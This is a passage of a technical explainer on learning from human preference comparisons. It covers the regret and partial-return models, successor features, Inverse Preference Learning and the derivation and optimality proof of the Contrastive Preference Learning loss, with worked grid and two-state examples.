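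Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues didn't test the bootstrapped return that Marklund and Van Roy proposed, which uses the rater's own beliefs about the future. Knox and colleagues ran the closest existing test, using a model that adds the optimal value of the end state to the partial return and ignores the start state. Policies learned with the regret model were near-optimal at least as often as policies learned with this model. But the test used the true optimal values instead of people's beliefs, and it compared the resulting policies, so it doesn't show which model better describes people's thinking.

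### Robots and language models

No published experiment appears to compare how well regret and partial return predict human judgements of robots or language models. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues list robotics as a subject for future research. Hejna and colleagues trained CPL on human comparisons of simulated robots, but its scores also depend on the training algorithm and the data, not only on how well regret predicts the comparisons.

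*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) offers indirect evidence from simulated control tasks. Eight people rated recordings from tasks such as Reacher, in which a robot arm has to touch a target. They often gave different ratings to recordings with similar returns, so they cared about something the task's reward didn't capture. It could have been the quality of the decisions, but it could also have been smooth movement or personal taste, and the study didn't test regret.

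For language models, *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* argues that people compare an answer with the best alternative they can imagine, and may therefore reject a choice that turned out well. This is close to the idea behind the regret model, but it still needs a test like the one in the delivery game. The test would have to use conversations or multi-step tasks, because comparisons of single responses hardly distinguish the two models.

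## How were regret-based comparisons used before, and what happens if they are mistaken for reward?

The regret model learned good driving from people's answers in the delivery game, but fitting it took more calculation than fitting the partial-return model. To test a candidate reward function under partial return, a program only adds up the rewards in each clip. Under regret, it also needs V* and Q*, the values under the best policy for that candidate. If the program raises the reward for a coin slightly, the best route from some cells may change, and so may the regret of clips that contain no coin. Strictly, the program would have to solve the reinforcement learning problem again after every adjustment, and Knox and colleagues trained their regret model for 5,000 rounds. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations, had the same problem at first.

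### Successor features

Knox and colleagues did the heavy computation once, before training. Their method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, quantities the program can read from each move. The delivery game had six features, for things such as coins, brick and sheep, so learning the reward meant learning six weights.

The successor features of an action are the total amounts of each feature that the agent can expect to collect if it takes that action and then follows a given policy:

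ψ(s, a) = expected sum of γᵗ φ(t), starting from state s and action a

φ(t) is the list of features for the move at step t. Multiplying each total by its weight and adding the results gives the action value Q(s, a) under that policy. ψ does not depend on the weights, so the program can calculate it once for each policy and reuse it whenever the weights change.

Suppose the van is ten moves from the destination. One stored policy drives straight there, making nine ordinary moves and then collecting the 50 points. Another takes a route that is two moves longer and passes a coin. With weights of −1 for a move, 1 for a coin and 50 for the destination, the direct route is worth 41 points and the longer one 40. If training raises the coin's weight to 4, the longer route is worth 43, which the program can calculate with a few multiplications.

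The highest value among the stored policies is used as an estimate of the optimal value. This estimate is never too high, because no stored policy does better than the optimal one, but it can be too low if none of them suits the current weights. Knox and colleagues replaced the maximum with a weighted average that strongly favours the highest values, which made it possible to train the weights by gradient descent.

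To collect policies for the human study, the researchers drew random weights between −50 and 50, solved the game for each set, and kept every new policy until 300 draws in a row produced none. This gave them 70 reward functions. They then removed any policy that was also optimal under the true reward, so that the program couldn't pick an optimal policy straight from its list.

The method also worked when moves had random results. Knox and colleagues built small grids in which some cells gave a prize or a loss with equal probability, and trained each preference model on 3,000 comparisons it had generated. With a prize of 1,000 points and a loss of 50, the regret model produced near-optimal policies on all ten grids and the partial-return model on none. The partial-return model probably failed because its comparisons rank the outcomes but give little information about whether the risk is worth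 taking.

Still, the method was used only in small tasks. Someone has to supply the features, and a camera image doesn't come with a list of them. In a task with a limited number of possible moves, each move can have its own feature, but then the program learns nothing about similar moves from a comparison about one. The stored policies also have to include good ones for whatever reward the training arrives at, which is hard to ensure in a complex task. Training was unstable even on the grid. The loss fell and then spiked, and Knox and colleagues kept the weights from its lowest point. Hejna and colleagues consider such algorithms brittle and unsuitable for complex tasks.

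### What the partial-return recipe learns from regret

Most researchers have kept the partial-return formula. In 2023, Knox and colleagues asked what these researchers learn if people's answers follow regret. Without discounting, the two preference models differ only in what they add up over each clip, which is the reward r in one and the optimal advantage A* in the other. The program isn't given a reward, so it searches for a function of states and actions whose sums best predict the answers. If the answers follow regret, that function is an estimate of the optimal advantage, even if the researcher calls it a reward. Estimating the advantage this way doesn't require solving the task repeatedly, because the program never has to work out the underlying reward.

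The researcher then gives this function to a reinforcement learning algorithm as the reward. Knox and colleagues proved that this does no harm if the estimate is exact:

1. No action has an optimal advantage above zero, so the agent can't earn a return above zero.
2. Every state has at least one action with an advantage of zero, so the agent can always earn a return of exactly zero.
3. The best achievable value is therefore zero in every state, and the value of an action is A*(s, a) + γ × 0 = A*(s, a).
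4. The agent prefers the actions with the highest advantage, which are the optimal actions in the original task.

The third step also makes the agent's discount factor irrelevant. In the earlier choice between 1 point now and 2 points one step later, a person with γ = 0.4 should take the point, because waiting has an advantage of −0.2. An agent that receives these advantages as rewards gets 0 for taking the point and −0.2 for waiting. Its best choice after waiting adds 0, so it takes the point whatever its own discount factor is. An agent that receives the original rewards and has a discount factor of 0.9 would wait.

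Knox and colleagues apply this to language models. The developers of ChatGPT and Llama 2 learned a score for single replies and then trained the model as if each reply were a complete task, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0. That is hard to justify if the scores are rewards, because conversations continue. If the scores are optimal advantages, the reply with the highest score is the best one for the rest of the conversation, so training can ignore later turns without choosing worse replies. The training procedure is the same under either interpretation, but this explanation of its success depends on people judging replies by regret.

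The advantage is also easier to learn from than the original reward. Programmers often add hints to a reward so that an agent learns faster, which they call reward shaping. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that adding γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) to the reward never changes the optimal policies, for any function Φ of the state. They singled out V* as an especially good choice of Φ. The expected reward for an action then becomes

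r + γ × expected V*(next state) − V*(state) = A*(state, action)

The optimal advantage is the original reward plus a term for how the action changes the best return the agent can expect afterward. The agent learns immediately that an action was a mistake, instead of waiting for the consequences.

Knox and colleagues tested this with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, on 100 random grids. It learned faster from both the exact advantage and an advantage estimated from 100,000 computer-generated comparisons than from the true reward. However, they had tuned the algorithm's settings on ten estimated advantage functions, which may have favoured the estimates.

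### When the agent won't finish, or finishes too soon

A constant added to every output is an especially harmful error in real estimates. As with learned rewards, comparisons between clips of the same length can't determine this constant.

On the grid where each move loses 1 point until the agent reaches the goal, a move towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a move away has −2. Adding 1.5 to both values gives a function that fits the comparisons just as well, with outputs of 1.5 and −0.5. An agent that always picks the action with the highest output still walks straight to the goal. But an agent that collects the outputs as rewards can gain 1 point each time it steps away and back, so it keeps doing this and never finishes. Adding a negative constant can have the opposite effect, making the agent end a task that it should continue.

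Knox and colleagues analysed this problem using loops, which are segments that start and end in the same state. In a task without randomness or discounting, an agent will repeat a loop forever if any loop has a positive total reward, and will eventually finish if every loop has a negative total. Whether this is harmful depends on whether the agent should finish.

The test of this idea used 90 tiny grids. The best policy was to keep going forever on 30 of them and to finish on the other 60. Varying the number of comparisons, the length of the clips and whether the answers contained errors gave 1,080 runs. Each run compared an agent that collected the outputs as rewards with one that picked the highest output. The two performed equally well in 1,005 runs. The loop totals correctly predicted which agent would do better in 73 of the other 75, and both agents were close to optimal in the last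 two.

The mistake was therefore usually harmless on these grids, which may help explain why partial-return methods work so well in practice. But Knox and colleagues couldn't determine what makes the best loop positive or negative, so a designer can't tell in advance whether a particular agent will have the problem.

One remedy is to subtract the highest output in each state from all the outputs there, so that the best action always scores 0. On the 90 grids, this removed every difference between the two agents. Knox and colleagues still advise against it. A designer who is sure that the answers follow regret doesn't need the subtraction and can pick the action with the highest output. If the answers actually follow partial return, the subtraction can change which behaviour is best.

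They prefer to extend clips beyond the end of the task. The agent stays in the final state, and every extra step scores 0. For example, one clip might show a single move to the goal followed by two steps in the final state, while another shows three moves towards the goal. Both have zero regret, so people who follow the regret model choose each clip half the time. The faulty outputs give each move 1.5, so the clips score 1.5 and 4.5, and the model predicts that people will choose the first only 5 per cent of the time. The comparisons therefore give evidence against the wrong constant. In the delivery game, the pairs in which one clip ended early also gave this evidence for the partial-return model.

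On 30 random grids, this method moved the highest output in each state closer to 0, though not all the way. It greatly improved the agent that used the outputs as rewards and made no noticeable difference to the one that picked the highest output. (A caption in the paper assigns the significant improvement to the second agent, which contradicts the main text and the theory.)

The method also assumes that people see no value in the time after a task ends. Knox and colleagues noted in 2022 that this may be wrong if finishing frees the agent to do something else useful.

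### Why not train a network to output advantages?

If the learned function is an advantage, reinforcement learning is unnecessary, because the agent can choose the action with the highest advantage. Knox and colleagues recommend this, and it is easy on a grid with four possible moves. For larger problems, Hejna and colleagues considered training a neural network to learn the advantage from comparisons, then training a policy to follow the network. They rejected this method because a network can fit the comparisons without representing a valid optimal advantage.

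Suppose a person prefers a clip in which a robot's gripper is close to a cup over one in which it is far away. An unconstrained network can fit this preference by giving every action near the cup a high score, but it then learns nothing about what the robot should do there. A valid optimal advantage function can't do this, because the best action in each state must score exactly 0. To fit the preference under this constraint, the network has to score the actions in the rejected clip below other actions available in the same states.

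Enforcing this rule means finding the highest output over all possible actions in every state of every clip. Even with only ten settings per joint, a seven-joint robot arm has ten million possible actions, and real joints move continuously. CPL uses maximum entropy reinforcement learning, which has a similar rule that exp(A*/α) must add up to 1 over all actions, where α is the weight on randomness in the policy. Hejna and colleagues consider this rule intractable to enforce on a large advantage network. CPL avoids the problem by training a policy, whose probabilities add up to 1 by construction.

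### Dropping the reward network

Hejna and Sadigh (2023) had already simplified the two-phase method in a different way. Their method, Inverse Preference Learning (IPL), removes the reward network, whose errors otherwise carry over to Q and then to the policy, but keeps the partial-return model.

It relies on the relationship between Q and the reward:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × expected V(next state)

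In the walk to the station, turning left has an action value of −10 and the next state has a value of −9, so the reward for that minute is −1. For a fixed policy, every Q function corresponds to exactly one reward function, so the program can learn Q and calculate the reward from it. IPL repeats three steps:

1. It calculates the implied reward for every step in both clips.
2. It adds up these rewards, applies the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts Q to predict the person's answers better.
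3. It updates V with a step from an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which moves the values towards those of an optimal policy.

The arbitrary constant is a problem here too. In a task that never ends, with γ = 0.99, adding 1 to every reward leaves the predictions unchanged but raises every Q value by 100, so the values could keep growing without converging. Hejna and Sadigh therefore added a penalty on large implied rewards, which leaves only one best-fitting reward function. They proved that IPL finds an optimal policy for that reward if the underlying reinforcement learning algorithm converges to an optimal policy. But the penalty fixes the constant by keeping rewards close to zero, and Knox and colleagues point out that work using such fixes doesn't discuss the assumptions about people's wishes behind them. In a task that can end early, the choice of constant can determine whether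 the agent tries to finish.

On offline tasks with real human comparisons, IPL performed about as well as methods that use much larger reward models, and its results varied less between runs. When Hejna and Sadigh limited all methods to very small networks, IPL did better than standard two-phase methods.

IPL still learns values by bootstrapping, a main source of instability in the two-phase method. It also still scores clips by their summed rewards, so it keeps the flaws of the partial-return model.

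## How does the maximum entropy identity turn comparisons into a loss on the policy?

Inverse Preference Learning removed the reward network but still had to learn values. CPL removes the values too, using an identity that links an action's optimal advantage to the probability that an optimal policy gives it. The policy's log-probabilities can then replace the advantages in the regret model.

This identity doesn't hold in ordinary reinforcement learning, where an optimal policy can take the best action every time. A slightly worse action and a disastrous one then both have a probability of zero, so the probabilities don't show how bad each one is, which the regret model requires. Maximum entropy reinforcement learning changes the goal so that the best policy takes every action some of the time, but takes worse actions less often.

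### A goal that rewards randomness

Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is. For a policy in state s, it is

entropy = − sum over actions of π(a|s) log π(a|s)

A choice that is certain has an entropy of 0, a fair coin toss has 0.69, and a choice among four equally likely actions has 1.39. Maximum entropy reinforcement learning looks for the policy that maximises

expected sum of γᵗ [r(sₜ, aₜ) − α log π(aₜ|sₜ)]

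The term −log π is large for an unlikely action, and its average over the policy's choices is the entropy. The agent therefore earns reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable. The temperature α sets the size of the bonus, and with α = 0 the agent maximizes reward alone. This temperature is separate from the noise in a person's choices, which the logistic formula describes.

Hejna and colleagues credit the identity to Ziebart's *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010). Ziebart wanted to predict what people do, and he tested his models on data that included over 100,000 miles of taxi driving. People pursue goals imperfectly, and a model that gives every action some probability can treat their lapses as random mistakes. In *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (2017), Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues wanted the same randomness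 in robots, because a policy that learns many ways of doing a task explores better and gives later training a better starting point.

The word "causal" in Ziebart's title means that the bonus covers only the agent's own choices, given what it knows at the time. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if the bonus covered the randomness of the whole run, the agent would gain by choosing actions with uncertain results, even risky ones. In the lottery example, buying a ticket would earn a bonus because the draw is random. If every action has only one possible result, the two kinds of entropy are the same.

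### Deriving the identity

The derivation uses "soft" versions of the two value functions, which include the entropy bonuses. From here on, Q, V and A mean the soft versions for the best policy under the new goal.

1. The soft action value is the immediate reward plus the discounted soft value of what follows: Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × expected V(next state). It leaves out the bonus for the present choice, which depends on how likely the policy makes that action.
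2. In each state, the best policy chooses its probabilities to maximise the sum over actions of π(a|s) × [Q(s, a) − α log π(a|s)].
3. At the maximum, the quantity in square brackets must be the same for every action. If it were higher for one action than for another, moving a little probability to the first would raise the total. (Moving probability also changes the bonuses, but these effects cancel.)
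4. The soft value V(s) is the average of the bracketed quantity over the policy's choices. Since the quantity is the same for every action, it equals V(s), so V(s) = Q(s, a) − α log π*(a|s).
5. Rearranging gives α log π*(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). The right-hand side is the soft advantage.

The identity is therefore

A*(s, a) = α log π*(a|s), or equivalently π*(a|s) = exp(A*(s, a)/α)

The probabilities in a state must also add up to 1. Substituting exp((Q − V)/α) for each of them and solving for V gives

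V(s) = α log [sum over actions of exp(Q(s, a)/α)]

This function, called a log-sum-exp, behaves like a softened maximum. It is never below the highest Q in the state, and it is further above that value when several actions are nearly as good. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, pointed out that replacing it with an ordinary maximum gives value iteration, the classic method of computing optimal behaviour backwards from the end of a task.

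Gleave and Toyer derive the same equations with Lagrange multipliers, a standard technique for maximising a function under constraints. One multiplier for each state and time step makes the action probabilities add up to 1, and the soft value comes from that multiplier. Their proof covers tasks of fixed length. Haarnoja and colleagues state the result for tasks that never end, with a temperature and a discount factor. They also cover continuous actions, such as the force on a robot's joint, for which an integral replaces the sum and π is a probability density.

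### A task with two states

Suppose an agent starts in state 1, where action L ends the task with a reward of 1 and action R gives no reward but leads to state 2. In state 2, action u ends the task with a reward of 2 and action d ends it with a reward of 0. We assume α = 1 and no discounting.

The calculation works backward from state 2, whose soft value is log(e² + e⁰) = 2.13. This is also the soft action value of R in state 1, because R gives no reward. The soft value of state 1 is then log(e¹ + e^2.13) = 2.41.

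| State | Action | Soft Q | Soft V | Soft advantage | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | u | 2 | 2.13 | −0.13 | 0.881 |
| 2 | d | 0 | 2.13 | −2.13 | 0.119 |
| 1 | R | 2.13 | 2.41 | −0.28 | 0.755 |
| 1 | L | 1 | 2.41 | −1.41 | 0.245 |

Each probability is the exponential of the advantage beside it. Under these probabilities, the agent earns an average reward of 1.58 and an entropy bonus of 0.83, which add up to 2.41, the value of state 1.

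The best action has an ordinary advantage of zero, but its soft advantage is zero only if the agent takes it every time. Here the best action, R, has a soft advantage of −0.28 because the agent sometimes takes L.

Suppose a person compares two one-step clips, one showing R and the other showing L. Under partial return, R scores 0 and L scores 1, so the predicted probability that the person chooses R is 27 per cent. Under the regret model, R's soft advantage exceeds L's by −0.28 − (−1.41) = 1.13, which makes the probability 75.5 per cent. The policy's own probabilities give the same figure: π(R) / (π(R) + π(L)) = 0.755 / (0.755 + 0.245) = 0.755. We can therefore predict the person's answers from the policy without any rewards or values.

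Knox and colleagues' regret model used ordinary advantages, which are 0 for R and −1 for L and give a probability of 73 per cent. Soft advantages give a slightly higher probability because state 2 offers another choice, and the agent earns a bonus for making it unpredictably. CPL thus assumes that people judge behaviour against an optimal policy that is somewhat random.

The temperature α controls how random the policy is. With α = 0.1, the agent takes L only about five times in 100,000. As α grows, the probability of R approaches two-thirds, because the rewards then have almost no effect and the agent chooses almost evenly among the three possible runs, two of which start with R.

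### From the identity to the loss

Hejna and colleagues start from the regret model, which scores a segment by its discounted sum of optimal advantages, and replace each advantage with α log π. The score of a segment becomes

S(σ) = sum over its steps of γᵗ α log π(aₜ|sₜ)

where π is now a neural network in training. The probability that a person prefers σ₁ to σ₂ is still logistic(S(σ₁) − S(σ₂)), and the loss is still the cross-entropy loss used to train reward models. If σ⁺ is the segment the person preferred and σ⁻ the one they rejected, then

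CPL loss = − average over comparisons of log logistic(S(σ⁺) − S(σ⁻))

CPL keeps the first phase of RLHF almost unchanged but trains a policy in place of the reward network, so it needs no second phase to produce the policy.

Each comparison raises the log-probabilities of the actions in the preferred segment and lowers those in the rejected one. The size of this effect is proportional to 1 − P, where P is the probability the policy gave to the person's choice, so comparisons that the policy already predicts well change it little.

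In the two-state task, suppose 1,000 people compare R with L and 755 choose R. If the policy takes R half the time, the 755 answers push its probability of R up more than the other 245 push it down. When that probability reaches 0.755, each answer for R pushes it up with a strength of 0.245 and each answer for L pushes it down with a strength of 0.755. Since 755 × 0.245 equals 245 × 0.755, the pushes cancel and the probability stops changing. The average loss there is about 0.56, compared with 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.64 at 0.9.

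For one-step segments that start in the same state, the policy's odds of choosing R over L are the person's odds of preferring R, raised to the power 1/α. With α = 1, the policy takes R as often as people prefer it to L. With a smaller α, it takes the preferred action more often. If α = 0.1, a 73 per cent preference, or odds of 2.7 to 1, becomes odds of about 22,000 to 1. A policy can therefore act almost without error even though its raters make many mistakes, provided the mistakes follow the logistic formula.

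The derivation uses the transition rule, next state and reward to define the soft values, but all three drop out of the loss once log π replaces the advantage. In the two-state task, the program learns that people usually prefer R, but not that R leads to a reward of 2. People prefer R because they know what comes afterwards. In the two-phase method, the reinforcement learning algorithm works out the consequences of each action. CPL relies on raters having already worked them out, so it depends heavily on the assumption that people can recognise good behaviour.

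### Why a policy's scores can't shift

On the grid in the previous section, adding 1.5 to every advantage did not change the predictions for clips of equal length, but it made an agent step back and forth forever.

A policy's scores can't shift this way. Adding 1.5 to the log-probabilities of R and L in state 1 would turn their probabilities from 0.755 and 0.245 into about 3.38 and 1.10. These add up to 4.48, but a policy's probabilities in each state must add up to 1.

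The rule applies separately in each state, which also solves the problem of the gripper and the cup. Raising the probability of one action near the cup lowers the probability of others in the same state, so a policy can't make them all more likely and can fit the preference only by changing how the robot behaves.

The network's design guarantees that the total probability over all actions is 1, so the program doesn't have to check this during training. If there are only a few possible actions, the network outputs one number per action, takes the exponential of each, and divides each exponential by the sum of them all. For continuous actions, Hejna and colleagues use a Gaussian, the bell-shaped curve, which always has a total area of 1. The network outputs the centre of the curve and, in some experiments, its width.

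This convenience restricts what the policy can represent. Haarnoja and colleagues note that the optimal policy under the maximum entropy objective can have several peaks, for example when a robot can pass an obstacle on either side. A single Gaussian has only one peak, so it may put the most probability on the middle path, which leads into the obstacle. Haarnoja and colleagues instead trained a separate network to draw actions from policies with several peaks.

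The scores of any policy CPL produces are valid soft advantages for some reward function, but not necessarily the rater's. Whether the two reward functions match depends on the data and on how people answer the comparisons.

### Training step by step

The figures come from Hejna and colleagues' experiments on simulated robot arms, in which they trained a policy that takes measurements rather than camera images as input.

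1. They collect a fixed set of recorded behaviour, cut it into segments of 64 steps, and obtain comparisons between segments.
2. They train the policy with behaviour cloning on all the segments, which raises the probability of every recorded action, good or bad. This takes 200,000 of the 500,000 training steps.
3. They draw 96 comparisons at random, which contain 12,288 states and actions.
4. For each state, the network calculates the log-probability of the recorded action. The program multiplies it by γᵗ and α, and adds up the results over each segment.
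5. The program puts the two sums for each comparison into the logistic formula, takes the negative logarithm and averages over the 96 comparisons.
6. It adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce this average, then returns to step 3.

Behaviour cloning is optional. It improved results on some tasks and worsened them on others, and Hejna and colleagues suspect it helps when the policy should stay close to the recorded behaviour. They also multiply the rejected segment's sum by 0.5 to correct for limited data.

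Step 4 is simple for a Gaussian policy with a fixed width, because the log-probability of a recorded action is a constant minus a multiple of the squared distance between that action and the policy's mean action. Hejna and colleagues drop the constant and use the negative squared distance. A segment therefore scores well if the policy's mean action is close to the recorded action at every time step.

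Suppose that at every step the network outputs 0.5 for one joint, while the preferred segment contains 0.6 and the rejected one 0.1. The squared distances are 0.01 and 0.16, so the preferred segment leads by 0.15 per step and by 9.6 over 64 steps. Without a temperature, the policy would predict the person's choice with a probability of more than 99.99 per cent, and the comparison would hardly affect training. With α = 0.1, the value used in these experiments, the lead is 0.96 and the probability is 72 per cent, so the comparison still affects training. Here α mainly scales long sums, and researchers have to choose it by trial. Hejna and colleagues used 0.2 for another group of tasks.

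The paper sets the discount factor γ in the loss to 1, so every step counts equally. In principle γ should match the rater's own discounting, and the paper lists this as a limitation because that discounting would be hard to measure or to prescribe. If a rater's γ were 0.99, the last of 64 steps should count 53 per cent as much as the first. Another limitation is memory, since the method must process whole segments together, whereas behaviour cloning can learn from single steps.

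### Contrastive learning and rankings

Contrastive methods train a network by showing it a positive example beside a negative one. One of them, noise-contrastive estimation, was proposed by Michael Gutmann and Aapo Hyvärinen in 2010. Their method learns a statistical model by telling real data apart from artificial noise. Hejna and colleagues show that the CPL loss has the same form, with the preferred segment as the positive example, the rejected segment as the negative, and the discounted sum of log-probabilities as the score.

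Gutmann and Hyvärinen used noise to avoid calculating a sum over all possible outcomes, whereas a CPL policy is normalized by design. CPL's negative examples are real behaviour that somebody rejected rather than noise, so they can be nearly as good as the positive ones. They still provide direct evidence about which actions to make less likely, which behaviour cloning on the preferred segments can't. Hejna and colleagues expect CPL to work well with large networks and data sets because other contrastive methods have, but this is an argument by analogy.

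The same substitution works when people rank several segments. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices: the person picks the best segment, then the best of those remaining, and so on. If the segments are numbered from best to worst and S is the score, then

P(ranking) = product over k of exp(Sₖ) / [exp(Sₖ) + exp(Sₖ₊₁) + … + exp(S_K)]

where K is the number of segments. With two segments, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

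The two-state task has three complete runs: R then u, L, and R then d. The optimal policy produces them with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and their scores are the logarithms of these probabilities. The chance that a person ranks R then u first is 0.665, and the chance that they then rank L second is 0.245 / (0.245 + 0.090) = 0.731. The chance of the whole ranking is the product, about 49 per cent, and the loss is its negative logarithm, 0.72.

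In each factor of the product, one segment is the positive example and all the lower-ranked segments are negatives. Hejna and colleagues identify this as a version of InfoNCE, a loss that Aaron van den Oord, Yazhe Li and Oriol Vinyals introduced in 2018 for learning representations of data.

When they have the full order of the segments, Hejna and colleagues also use a simpler method that applies the ordinary two-segment loss to every pair in a batch. A batch of 64 segments gives 2,016 comparisons, and the network processes each segment only once. In their experiments with camera images, this improved results slightly on some tasks.

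## Does minimising the loss recover the optimal policy?

In the two-state task, training stopped when the policy took R 75.5 per cent of the time, as the optimal policy does. Hejna and colleagues prove that, in general, the policy that minimises the CPL loss is the optimal policy for the reward people have in mind, provided their choices follow the regret model exactly and the number of comparisons is unlimited.

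Here, the optimal policy is the one that maximises the maximum entropy objective. In the two-state task, it earns an average reward of 1.58, while an agent that always takes R and then u earns 2.

### Every policy is optimal for some reward

The proof relies on a property that Hejna and colleagues call consistency. An advantage function is consistent if it is the optimal advantage function for some reward. They show that the scores of any policy, α log π(a|s), are consistent, and that the scores themselves can serve as the reward:

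1. Take any policy π′ that gives every action some probability, and set the reward to r(s, a) = α log π′(a|s).
2. At each step, an agent following a policy π collects this reward plus the bonus −α log π(a|s). Averaged over its choices in a state, the total is −α times the sum of π(a|s) log [π(a|s)/π′(a|s)]. That sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two policies choose identically in the state and positive otherwise.
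3. The agent therefore can't earn more than zero, and it earns exactly zero only by following π′. So π′ is the optimal policy for this reward.
4. The best value in every state is zero, so the soft advantage of each action equals its reward, α log π′(a|s).

In the two-state task, this gives rewards of −0.28 for R, −1.41 for L, −0.13 for u and −2.13 for d. The original rewards were 0, 1, 2 and 0, yet both sets have the same optimal policy.

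Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe all the rewards that lead to a given policy. For every choice of a value v(s) for each state, there is exactly one:

r(s, a) = α log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × expected v(next state)

Setting v to zero everywhere gives the scores. Setting it to 2.41 in state 1 and 2.13 in state 2 recovers the original rewards; for R, −0.28 + 2.41 − 2.13 = 0. The task has four rewards, but a policy has only one free probability in each of the two states, so it leaves two numbers undetermined. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result from finite tasks to very general sets of states and actions.

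Regret comparisons can't distinguish between these rewards, because they all have the same soft advantages. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) counts this as a strength of regret. Under partial return, by contrast, the chance of R being preferred to L is 27 per cent with the original rewards and 75.5 per cent with the rewards made from log-probabilities.

More comparisons tend to improve CPL's estimate of the advantages, but even perfect advantages don't determine the reward. Hejna and colleagues are therefore not strictly right that more comparisons only improve CPL's implicit estimate of the person's reward. The difference matters if the environment changes. Suppose that R now ends the task instead of leading to state 2. Under the original rewards, the agent should switch to taking L 73 per cent of the time. The log-probability rewards still favour R, and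 so does the policy trained by CPL. CPL would need new comparisons, whereas a correct reward function would still apply.

Consistency alone is also a weak guarantee. Even an untrained policy that picks actions at random is consistent, since it is optimal when every reward is the same. Consistency rules out impossible advantage functions, such as the one that scored every action near the cup highly, but only the comparisons can show which of the possible ones is right.

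### Why only one policy fits all the answers

The first step of the recovery proof is to write the average cross-entropy for each pair of segments as the sum of the entropy of people's answers, which no policy can change, and the KL divergence between the true and predicted probabilities. In the two-state task, the lowest loss is 0.56, which is the entropy of people's answers. The optimal policy reaches it because its divergence is zero.

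Hejna and colleagues write that the loss can reach zero, and cite the identifiability theorem of Knox and colleagues as the reason. The divergence can reach zero, but the cross-entropy stays positive as long as people sometimes disagree or make mistakes. That theorem isn't needed for this, because any preference model, including partial return, can reach zero divergence on answers it generated itself. The proof has to show that only one policy reaches zero divergence.

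Write A* for the true soft advantages and Â for the learned scores, α log π. At zero divergence, the learned scores predict every probability correctly, so the gap in total score between any two segments must be the same under Â as under A*. With α = 1, this means that

exp(Â(σ₁)) × exp(A*(σ₂)) = exp(A*(σ₁)) × exp(Â(σ₂))

where Â(σ) and A*(σ) are the sums over a segment. The published proof adds up both sides over every possible last action of σ₁. In each state the exponentials of the advantages add up to 1, so the last step disappears from both sides. Repeating this removes σ₁ entirely and leaves exp(A*(σ₂)) = exp(Â(σ₂)). The same procedure shortens σ₂ to a single step, which shows that the learned and true advantages are equal everywhere.

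The proof that minimising the loss recovers the optimal policy works only without discounting. With discounting, the last advantage in a segment of k steps has weight γᵏ⁻¹, and the exponentials of the weighted advantages don't add up to 1. With γ = 0.9 and two-step segments, the optimal policy's exponentials add up to 0.755^0.9 + 0.245^0.9 = 1.06 in state 1 and to 1.04 in state 2. These sums depend on the policy, so they cancel only if we assume that the learned and optimal policies are already the same.

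The theorem still holds with discounting, by a slightly different argument:

1. Take two segments that pass through the same states with the same actions, except that the last action is a in one and b in the other.
2. Everything before the last action cancels, so the gap between their scores is γᵏ⁻¹ [A(s, a) − A(s, b)], where s is the last state.
3. The learned and true gaps are equal, and both contain the factor γᵏ⁻¹. Dividing by it gives Â(s, a) − Â(s, b) = A*(s, a) − A*(s, b).
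4. This is true for every pair of actions in s, so the learned advantages can differ from the true ones only by a constant for that state: Â(s, a) = A*(s, a) + c(s).
5. The exponentials of A*/α add up to 1 in each state, so those of Â/α add up to exp(c(s)/α). Since Â comes from a policy, they must also add up to 1, and c(s) is therefore zero.

Some states can never come last in a segment of the required length. For example, no action leads to state 1, so it can't be the last state in a two-step segment. For these states, we can use the scores already found for later actions. The segment "R then u" can be compared with L followed by an extra step after the task has ended, which scores zero. The score of u is known from the steps above, so this comparison gives the gap between the scores of R and L.

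This argument doesn't rely on Knox and colleagues' theorem, but it assumes more about the rater. Their theorem uses only the ranking of segments, whereas recovering the policy's exact probabilities requires people to err in the proportions that the logistic formula predicts. Knox and colleagues criticised partial return for a similar dependence. The consequences are milder for CPL, because when raters compare two actions in one state, the better action still ends up more probable as long as they choose it more often than not.

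### If α or the discount factor is wrong

The theorem also requires a network that can represent the optimal policy, and enough comparisons to cover every state and action, which no real data set provides. Two further requirements concern α and γ, which the designer has to set.

In principle, α describes how random the person's ideal policy is relative to the noise in their answers. If the true value is 1 but the designer uses 0.5, the policy would learn from comparisons of R with L to take R 90.5 per cent of the time instead of 75.5. If the designer uses 2, it would take R 64 per cent of the time. R is still the more likely action in each case, so a wrong α mostly makes the policy too deterministic or too random. However, comparisons between actions in different states no longer fit exactly, because normalisation now shifts the scores by a different amount in each state.

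*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) reports a similar tolerance in methods that infer a reward from observed behaviour, which can handle any error in α under the maximum causal entropy model. This is probably because a wrong α multiplies the log-probability term in the reward formula above by a constant, which doesn't change how that term ranks actions.

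For the robot policies that Hejna and colleagues trained with a fixed-width Gaussian, the loss depends on α only through its ratio to the variance. For the same mean actions, a variance of 0.5 and an α of 0.1 give exactly the same loss as a variance of 5 and an α of 1, so these comparisons can teach the policy where to centre its actions but not how much to vary them.

A wrong discount factor makes CPL misweight actions according to when they occur in a segment. Suppose two actions lead to the same next state, but one is better by 1 point, and the rater's γ is 0.99. If two 64-step segments differ only in this action at the first step, the rater picks the better segment 73 per cent of the time. If they differ only at the last step, the rater picks it 63 per cent of the time. With γ set to 1, as in Hejna and colleagues' experiments, CPL predicts the same percentage in both cases, so the fitted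 value falls somewhere in between. The learned policy still favours the better action, but by too little.

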